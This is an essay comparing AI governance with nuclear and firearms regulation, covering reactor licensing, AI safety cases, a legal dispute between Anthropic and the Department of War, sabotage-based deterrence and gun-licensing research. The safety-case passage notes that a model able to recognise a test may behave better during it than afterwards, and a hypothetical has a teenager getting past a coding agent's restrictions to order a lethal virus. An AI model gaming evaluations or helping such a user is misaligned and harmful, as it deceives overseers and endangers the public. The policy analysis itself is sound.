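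One way to start is to build the checks for another purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes enforcing US export rules through video inspections of data centres and audits of cloud companies, and then using the experience in any later treaty. This fits Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system. The risk, which Baker's history brings out, is that China may not trust a system that the United States built to keep chips away from it. The IAEA belongs to no single country, so its findings can be credible abroad when national intelligence claims are not.

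An agreement on AI would also have to offer something different in return for inspections. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspectors and received access to civil nuclear technology, but Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what China would get for letting inspectors into its data centres, and neither government has yet proposed an answer.

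## Nuclear weapons: state ownership, licensed operators and deterrence

IAEA inspectors check what governments declare, but each country decides who may own nuclear material and run the plants. In 1946, the US Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nearly everything nuclear. In 1954, it let private companies run reactors if they first convinced a regulator that the reactors were safe. A person who wants nuclear-style rules for AI companies could mean either arrangement.

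### The monopoly of 1946

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, while diplomats were still arguing over the Baruch Plan. The act set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians with David Lilienthal as its first chairman. The government took ownership of all fissile material and almost every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about bombs was secret as soon as someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could be executed.

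Contractors still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. They supplied the managers and scientists, but they owned neither the plants nor the plutonium and had no say in how the government used the bombs.

The monopoly was unusually easy to set up because the government had already paid for the plants during the war, it was the only customer, and there was no civilian industry to take over. AI developers, by contrast, own their models and sell access to customers throughout the economy. A government that wanted a monopoly on frontier models would have to buy or seize working businesses and decide what to do about their customers.

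### Proving that a reactor is safe

In 1954 Congress wanted private money for nuclear power stations, so it passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies build and own reactors under a licence. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and has kept its monopoly on the weapons. At first the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it was too keen on promoting the industry to regulate it well, so in 1974 Congress gave the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

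A company traditionally submits a preliminary safety analysis and applies for a construction permit before building, then submits a final analysis and applies for an operating licence before loading fuel. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for the permit and licence together.

The analysis covers a list of accidents the plant has to survive, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Engineers calculate how fast the water escapes, how fast the emergency pumps replace it, and how hot the fuel gets in the meantime. The metal tubes around the fuel have to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts with steam and turns brittle. The regulator's staff check the calculations and sometimes run their own. A committee of outside experts reviews the case, and opponents can challenge it at a hearing.

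A company applying for a reactor licence has the burden of proof, so it does not get one if the evidence is inconclusive. It must provide "reasonable assurance" that the public has adequate protection, which is less than proof that no accident can happen. Once the reactor is running, the people at its controls need their own licences, inspectors work at the site, and the regulator can order a shutdown.

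The quality of a safety analysis depends on which accidents it considers. Before 1979 regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident that year at Three Mile Island, a licensed plant in Pennsylvania, began with a minor fault, after which a valve stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

### The same proof from AI developers

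Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license developers of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke their licences. In 2024 Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed "affirmative safety", an approach closer to reactor licensing. A developer would have to show that its activities kept certain risks below limits set by a regulator.

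The written argument is usually called a safety case. Clymer and another group of colleagues described four arguments that a developer might make in one. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or, if it is capable, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If the controls are too weak, the developer could present evidence that the model would not try to cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of other AI systems with a good record, which would be a very unusual argument in an application to run a reactor.

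Engineers can calculate the temperature of reactor fuel from well-understood physics. There is no comparable way to work out from a model's weights what it will do in every situation, so developers rely heavily on tests. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about three million if the limit is one in a million. The tests also have to resemble what users will try, including users who spend weeks looking for a request that works. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

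Licensing AI before training is also awkward because a developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it, whereas a power company knows how much heat its reactor will produce before building it. A permit to start training would therefore have to rest mostly on the developer's security and its plan for stopping if something went wrong.

Even so, this part of nuclear law fits hosted models fairly well, because the company that runs the servers is easy to find and can switch the model off. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes an operator, and a regulator cannot examine them all.

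### Anthropic and the Department of War

The United States has no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Acts. When the government and an AI company were in dispute in early 2026 over military uses of a model, officials turned to laws on government purchasing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. By January 2026, its terms allowed the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude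 and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but not the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

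Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in separate courts.

The law Lin was applying covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. The government's main technical worry was that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company had no access to models already installed on military systems. Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans, but noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

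A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that even if Anthropic had no remote switch, it decides through training how each new version behaves, and the military will need new versions. The majority also found that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

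Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", suggested that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, and Anthropic had been open about its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

The warning seems fair. On the majority's reading, almost any AI developer could become a supply chain risk by insisting on a restriction, because every developer shapes its models through training. A reactor applicant can satisfy the regulator with evidence of safety, whereas Anthropic probably had to give up the two limits to satisfy the Department.

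By September, the Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

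In 1946, Congress created a government monopoly on fissile material because the material was dangerous. Hegseth did nothing similar with Claude, since he removed it from military systems but left Anthropic in possession of the weights.

### Thompson's argument from power

A few days after Hegseth's announcement, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that a clash of this kind was bound to happen if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from something Amodei had said in January about selling advanced chips to China, that it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally and reasons as follows:

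1. International law depends on power. Nobody can enforce it against a country that is strong enough to resist.
2. A few technologies, including nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea.
3. If AI is at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
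4. The United States will not tolerate a rival power base within its borders that insists on independence.

Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, it should expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a forecast. Thompson says that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the military. He also points out that Hegseth's order, read literally, would ruin Anthropic by cutting it off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres it uses. This is good evidence that Anthropic is not an independent power, since North Korea's leaders do not depend on cloud companies in this way.

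A forecast can still be a good reason to act, since governments would be foolish to wait until a company could resist them. But if the danger is in who will control very powerful AI, it applies to every frontier developer. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and it still has its own weights. That agreement would not stop it from becoming a rival power later. The forecast supports a general law on the control of very powerful models, perhaps with a capability threshold, but it is a weak reason to punish one supplier over two contract terms.

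Amodei's comparison was about keeping a dangerous capability from a rival state, which is an argument for export controls. Thompson uses it to decide who should control AI at home, but a person can believe that China should not have the chips without believing that Washington should own the models. Thompson also applies the comparison only in part. The article argues that AI is the best defence against AI and that open-source models therefore make the world safer, an argument hardly anyone would make about nuclear weapons.

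Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only a prediction of what the United States will do. Thompson acknowledges this, calling the argument "basic and brutal" and separating it from a moral argument by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. That is a reason to think the government is right. The prediction that a government will crush a rival is not, because governments have predictably done many things they had no right to do.

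Luckey's argument supports laws passed by Congress and the Department's freedom to buy from someone else, but democratic control of the army does not require every supplier to sell on the army's terms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also thinks that companies probably should not set policy limits on the military, but he argues that the government should simply have cancelled the contract. The nuclear precedent fits Ball's position better than Hegseth's, because Congress created the 1946 monopoly by an ordinary public law that provided compensation for private property the government took.

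### Smith and the monopoly on force

The economist Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because if a private militia could defeat its army, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why private citizens may own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so a company that demands full control of it is asking for something like a private nuclear arsenal.

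Smith takes this argument further than Thompson, claiming that if one company controlled a superintelligence, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and that if several companies each had one, a handful of warlords would. In Smith's view, no state could reasonably be expected to accept either outcome, and Anthropic can only overthrow the state or submit to it.

This version has the advantage of covering all frontier developers, and it gives a reason why the state should act as well as a prediction that it will. The reason is that without a state monopoly on force, nobody has the protection of law. But forbidding private groups to use force is different from obliging them to help the state use it, and a monopoly on force requires only the first. For example, an arms maker can refuse to sell shells to the army without raising a militia. Anthropic's two limits were refusals of this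 kind, so the choice between overthrow and submission leaves out what the company was doing.

Smith's concern is stronger where possession of the model is itself the threat. The state would then need control over the weights even if the developer cooperated. That could mean ownership, as in 1946, or licensing with the power to shut a developer down, as in 1954. Preserving the state's monopoly on force does not by itself determine which is needed. Private companies run reactors containing dangerous material without threatening the government, because the government could stop almost anything they tried to do with it.

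### Whether the Pentagon would do better

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, replied that the Pentagon is no better qualified than a private company to be the steward of powerful AI. As his reply shows, even if a company should not have sole control of something dangerous, it does not follow that a defence ministry should. Patel also thinks AI is more like industrialisation than a single weapon.

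Luckey could answer that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. That answer is fairly persuasive for nuclear weapons, partly because a government has little use for them against its own people. A government has more use for AI against its own people. One of the two disputed limits concerned surveillance of Americans, and an administration that can watch its opponents closely may be harder to vote out. A government monopoly on AI would therefore need stronger checks on the government than the nuclear monopoly did, such as courts and legislators with access to what the models are doing.

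State ownership does not prevent one person from having too much power over the bomb. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, considers this the useful part of the comparison, because the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Regulators who follow the nuclear example could also require more than one person to approve such decisions about AI, whether a company or the state owns the system.

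### A Manhattan Project for AI

The comparison has also inspired calls for the government to build advanced AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build it. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the US government needs to create time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

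A race leaves less time for that, and the Manhattan Project is a reason to be wary of one. American leaders began it because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving Los Alamos at about that time.

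The wartime project is also a misleading model of what success in AI would look like. Its engineers had to produce a particular device for a single customer, the army, and a test in the desert showed that it worked. If AI's strategic value rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, there may be no single moment when one side has won, and a government that plans around such a moment could neglect harms that occur in the meantime.

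### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that saw its rival start such a project might not wait for it to finish. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this possibility in 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain dominance by building a superintelligence, others could secretly degrade its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this should deter each of them from trying. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by telling one another how they would escalate, giving rivals some view into their data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

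MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Each threatened to retaliate, and neither had to do so as long as nobody launched. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so it may have to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone. The closer nuclear precedents are Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither attack ended the programme it targeted, and the Osirak bombing may have pushed Saddam Hussein to pursue a larger one in secret.

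Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks. There is no clear line that a project must not cross, rivals cannot see much of what a developer is doing, and it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Retaliation is uncertain, and sabotage may not work. Wildeford also finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of how states will behave or a recommendation, an ambiguity also present in the argument about Anthropic.

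The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of superintelligence. Its paper *Refining MAIM* accepts the general picture of the rivalry but doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible, particularly because sabotage may fail to prevent progress. Developers save copies of a model's weights as they train it. If an attacker destroys the data centre in the eleventh week, the developer may resume training elsewhere from a copy saved in the tenth.

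AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing what a rival is doing is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that a suspicious project really is a bid for superintelligence, q the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss if the bid succeeded, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Attacking looks worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C. If q is 0.5, C is 10 and L is 100, the attacker needs to be more than 20% sure. If L is 1,000, because losing would be a disaster, the threshold falls to 2%. If governments attacked at that threshold, 49 of every 50 attacks would hit projects that were not bids for superintelligence. Waiting for good evidence reduces the risk of starting a war over an ordinary product, but the government may then act too late.

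Better computer security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Thompson's article raises the possibility that if China could not get advanced AI, it might destroy the factories in Taiwan that make the chips so that nobody else could get it either. China could do this without knowing anything about a particular training run, but the attack could start a war with the United States.

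Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call MAIM's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, replies that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response can be self-defence. It also predicts that governments will come to regard such a bid as a grave act, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction. Both points address whether an attack would be justified once a government knew what its rival was building, but not how the government would find out.

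## Guns: deciding who may have the technology

Americans own roughly 400 million guns, while the world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors. There are too many guns to inspect, so American law mostly tries to screen buyers. Guns are therefore the natural comparison for anyone who thinks the danger of AI depends on who is using it. The comparison has not settled much, because people who want licences for AI and people who want everyone to have it both cite guns to support their position.

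### Ordinary guns, machine guns and prohibited buyers

US federal law treats most rifles, shotguns and handguns as ordinary goods with a background check at the point of sale. Buyers do not have to give a reason for the purchase. The National Firearms Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the gangland shootings of the Prohibition years, covers a smaller class of weapons: machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "destructive devices" such as grenades and cannon. Owners have to register each item with the government. To deter buyers, Congress also put a $200 tax on each transfer, worth more than $4,500 in today's money. It never raised the tax, so inflation made it less of a deterrent. Since January 2026 the tax has been zero for everything in the class except machine guns and destructive devices.

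For machine guns, the federal regulations in the eCFR also let officials approve a transfer only if it involves a government body or if someone lawfully possessed the gun before May 19, 1986. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, must approve each sale of these older guns. No more can be added to the legal stock, so they can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and criminals very rarely use them. The freeze works only while machine guns are hard to make, and cheap parts that convert an ordinary pistol into a machine gun have started to undermine it.

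Whether someone may buy an ordinary gun depends on who they are. Federal law bars people who have felony convictions, are under certain domestic-violence restraining orders, or have been committed to a mental institution by a court, along with several other groups. At a licensed dealer, the buyer shows identification and fills in a form, and the dealer sends the details to an FBI system that searches criminal and other records. The answer usually comes within minutes. If the FBI has not decided after three business days, the dealer can generally go ahead with the sale.

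By ATF's count, dealers stopped more than 870,000 sales to prohibited people between November 1998 and September 2005. Nobody knows how many of those people got a gun somewhere else, and federal law does not require private sellers to run a background check.

### A reason to own a gun

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's states and territories agreed to license every gun owner, register every gun and require a "genuine reason" for having one. Farming, hunting and target shooting count, but self-defence does not. An Australian buyer therefore has to give the police grounds for approval, much as a power company has to make the case for its reactor, whereas the FBI has to find grounds for refusing an American buyer.

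The agreement also banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the government bought back about 650,000 guns. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that compared Australia with a weighted mix of 28 other countries. After the buyback, homicides fell relative to the mix, but suicides did not. Road deaths, which a buyback could hardly affect, showed no change, so it is less likely that a general improvement in Australian life explains the fall in homicides.

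Licensing a gun owner still means predicting how that person will behave, and the prediction can be wrong. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and one of them had a valid licence and six registered guns.

The United States could not simply copy the Australian rule, because the Second Amendment to its constitution protects the right "to keep and bear arms". The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this right belongs to individuals and includes keeping a handgun at home for self-defence. In 2022 it struck down a New York law that made people show a special need before they could carry a handgun in public. A rule that refused to accept self-defence as a reason would almost certainly fail in court.

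Comparing AI to guns means different things in different countries. An American who says that AI is like a gun may be claiming a right to have it, while an Australian is probably proposing a licence. Very few countries have anything like the Second Amendment, and even in the United States no court has treated a language model as a weapon that citizens have a right to keep. Anyone who claims a right to AI on these grounds therefore needs reasons that would also persuade an Australian.

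### What permit laws did in Missouri and Connecticut

Some American states come closer to licensing. Under a permit-to-purchase law, a buyer first applies to the police or another authority, which runs the background check and issues a permit. Private sellers, like dealers, have to ask for the permit. Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995. Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a licence from the local sheriff since 1921, and repealed the requirement in August 2007.

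*Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) compared Missouri with its eight neighbours before and after the repeal. Because a recession began at almost the same time and might have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones, the paper split the neighbours into those that had started with more gun homicide than Missouri and those that had started with less. If the recession explained Missouri's change, Missouri should have ended up between the two groups.

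| Gun homicides per 100,000 people per year | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| Neighbours that started higher | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
| Neighbours that started lower | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

Missouri's rate rose by 1.3 more than the first group's and 0.9 more than the second's, or 17% to 27% more gun homicides than the neighbours' trends would predict. Hasegawa and colleagues then ran the same comparison on other states, as if each had repealed a permit law in 2007. Only two of the 38 states in one version of this test, and one of the 37 in the other, showed a larger apparent effect than Missouri.

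Two other changes might explain Missouri's rise. The state adopted a Stand Your Ground law, which widens the right to kill in self-defence, on the same day it dropped the permits, and the unrest in Ferguson in 2014 may have made policing less effective. But Missouri's rise was already larger than those of both comparison groups by 2013, before the unrest. Sixteen other states adopted Stand Your Ground laws within a few years, and only one of them had a bigger rise than Missouri in either comparison. This makes the Stand Your Ground law a less likely explanation, but it can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

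*Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, used a different method and produced a much larger estimate. It compared Missouri with a "synthetic" Missouri, a weighted blend of other states chosen to match Missouri's past death rates closely. Relative to this blend, gun homicide rose by 47.3% after the repeal, and homicide without guns rose by 18.1%. Repealing a handgun permit law should have little effect on killings without guns, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent, and that likely accounts for some of the 47.3%.

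Connecticut's permit law reduced gun homicide by an estimated 27.8%, according to the same method. An earlier synthetic-control study, whose data ended in 2005, estimated a 40% drop. The effect looks real, but the first estimate was too high.

Degli Esposti and colleagues call the evidence for permit laws compelling, but note that all the synthetic-control studies of them rely on only two states, Connecticut and Missouri, and that one academic co-wrote seven of the 17 gun studies in their review. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) counts only permit laws that cover every kind of gun, which excludes Missouri's. Across 48 states from 1976 to 2022, those laws were associated with 18.3% less gun homicide, with a plausible range from 2% to 32%, and no clear change in other homicides. Laws that extended background checks to all sales without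 requiring a permit showed no benefit. Siegel concedes that states may be more likely to adopt permits when their gun homicide rates are already low or falling.

RAND (2026) finished a ten-year review of American gun research in January with an edition covering 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. It is now more confident that permit laws may reduce homicide. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still rates that evidence "limited", the lowest of its three positive grades. The grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) uses "limited" to mean that at least one sound study found an effect and no equally good study contradicted it. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence strong. Rosanna Smart, who co-directed RAND's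 project, told The Trace (2024) that for one of the laws in the review, it is "really hard to say" what would happen if a new state adopted it.

RAND rates ordinary background checks more favorably than Siegel does. It finds moderate evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicide, and that extending them to private sales reduces homicide overall. Enforcement may explain part of the disagreement. When Washington State extended its checks in 2014, gun owners held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capital, and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce a similar law there. A check that people can easily avoid may show no effect in the statistics even if it would work when followed. Permits may work better because the buyer usually has to deal with the police directly, and because the police search state records that the federal check can miss.

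RAND's best-supported finding is that laws requiring owners to lock up their guns reduce suicides, accidents and homicides among children and teenagers. The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty on developers to protect model weights from theft. People who compare AI to guns discuss this far less than who should be a customer.

### Smith, guns and cars

Alongside his argument about the monopoly on force, Noah Smith asks in Noahpinion why nobody regulates AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, the way governments regulate guns. An agent may be able to carry out harm that a chatbot can only teach someone to do. Smith imagines Eric, a teenager whose crush has rejected him. Eric gets around a coding agent's restrictions and tells it to design a lethal virus with a long incubation period, find a laboratory to make it, and have a sample sent to his bedroom.

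Smith answers by comparing AI agents to cars. A driver can plough into a crowd, but he argues that controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy, and that keeping ordinary people away from AI agents would too. He suspects the real reason for not restricting agents is that nobody has yet used one to kill a lot of people, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

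Cars are a strange example of something governments leave alone. A driver has to pass a test and carry a licence, the car has to have number plates, and nearly every American state requires insurance. Most states require none of these from someone buying a hunting rifle. Cars show that governments can license the users of a technology the economy depends on, as long as almost everyone can get the licence. This makes cars a better model for AI than Smith suggests.

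Licensing users stops working when one user can do enormous harm. Suppose ten million people use a technology, ten of them want to commit a massacre, and a licensing check stops nine of the ten. If the tenth has a rifle or a truck, he may kill dozens of people, but the check has still prevented most of the deaths. If he has Eric's virus, millions may die, and it hardly matters that the other nine were stopped. Smith thinks AI may soon make harm on that scale possible for one user, in which case his own answer about cars would no longer apply to it.

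Smith also says, incorrectly, that Americans can't own a tank with a working main gun. Federal law lets them if they register the gun as a destructive device, and a few collectors have done so. The mistake is small, but it leaves out the option that might interest a regulator most, a middle course between open sale and a ban. The National Firearms Act lets people own certain weapons if they register them and pass close checks, and a government could treat some uses of AI the same way.

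Eric also needs a company to make the virus's genetic material. That company could check what it is making and for whom, and could stop him even if no AI company ever looked at his record.

### The argument for wide possession

Dylan Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* draws the opposite lesson from guns. The conservative magazine American Thinker published the essay in September 2023, and the website ZeroHedge reposted it that month. Dean accepts that nuclear weapons are safest in a few hands, because a nuclear exchange destroys both sides and only a rational owner can be trusted to see that. But he argues that the best answer to a mass shooter is another person with a gun, and that letting only the state have guns leads to tyranny, while letting only criminals have them leads to plunder.

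He then applies this to intelligence. A defendant without legal training is at a great disadvantage against a prosecutor, so the US constitution guarantees a lawyer. Likewise, he argues, someone facing a company or government with a powerful AI needs an AI too. Open-weight models provide one, while regulation would leave the technology with a few large companies. The comparison has lasted. Wroe (2026) opens *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* with the same slogan about good guys with guns.

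Dean's argument depends on the claim that more armed citizens mean less violence, which is doubtful even before it is applied to AI. The closest test is the spread of "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. In 2020 RAND found limited evidence that these laws increase violent crime. According to Napoletano, the latest edition of RAND's review gives its highest grade to the evidence that they increase both violent crime and homicide. The effect is still disputed. Degli Esposti and colleagues report a study of 33 states that found 13% to 15% more violent crime ten years after such laws, and a reanalysis of it that found decreases more often. RAND also says that research on defensive gun use has large gaps. Still, this evidence gives little support to a policy of safety through more guns.

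The lawyer is a better example than the gun, but a lawyer can help because a court hears the defence before it decides, while an attacker doesn't wait for one. Whether a second AI can undo what the first one did depends on how quickly it can act and whether the damage is reversible.

Dean's case is much stronger where the threat is the state or a dominant company. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that such models let activists fight authoritarian governments. A rifle is not much use against an army, but a model on a laptop can help a dissident without defeating the government's AI. She can use it to translate, write and analyse documents without a company reading her requests or closing her account. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over surveillance makes this a plausible worry in democracies too. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute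 calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

The privacy that protects the dissident also protects Eric, and the argument from freedom applies to both. It is a good reason to publish the weights of models that would be of little use to Eric, but it doesn't show that every model should be public. Someone who cares about dissidents can hold both views.

Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, written for gun owners, objects on more practical grounds to a campaign group's proposal to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development. It concedes that rules on large developers might work for a while, because a big data centre is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But it argues that as computing gets cheaper, someone will eventually be able to do the same work in a basement, much as people can now print guns at home.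 It would rather limit what AI is connected to, for example by keeping it away from power plants and dangerous chemicals.

The prediction about cheaper computing fits the evidence that compute requirements are falling. It supports treating licensing as temporary rather than skipping it, because even a few years of licensing could help a lot. Keeping AI out of power plants is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it would not stop attackers, who would connect to a plant's systems without permission.

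### Software flaws and viruses

For software, there is a serious case that wide possession helps the defence as much as the attack. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe*, Saxe (2026) points out that there are far more defenders than attackers and that they have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can have a model search it for flaws before they release it. A skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it wants, so defenders, who are losing anyway, have more to gain. AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years, but attackers have not transformed their operations with it.

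This is only partly reassuring. If skilled attackers can already get in anywhere, a strong model helps them little, but it greatly helps unskilled attackers, who are far more numerous. Defenders also have to write and install fixes for the flaws they find. A software company may write a fix in a day, but a hospital may take months to install it, and the published fix shows attackers where to look. Saxe seems right that what matters is who adopts the tools and how fast, and that favours large technology companies more than hospitals.

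Companies on both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. In September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). Anthropic sells access to closed models. The main voice on the other side is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

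Restrictions can hinder defenders. In *開放權重之爭* ("The open-weights dispute"), the pseudonymous blogger knightmare (2026) writes that after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, commercial models reportedly could not distinguish the investigators' requests from an attacker's, so the company used an open model from Z.ai. A blog is weak evidence for the details, but a filter could easily make this mistake.

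Defence looks harder in biology. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview in November that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users can remove the restrictions and use the models to make biological weapons (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). Lopez Conte (2026) raises a similar concern in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, and finds that policy has not kept up with the spread of open models to malicious groups.

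One reason for doubt is that someone can know how to make a virus and still fail to make one. In a trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, so the models made no detectable difference. The result is evidence that hands-on skill was a real barrier then, but AI has improved greatly since, so the trial can't show how much of that barrier remains.

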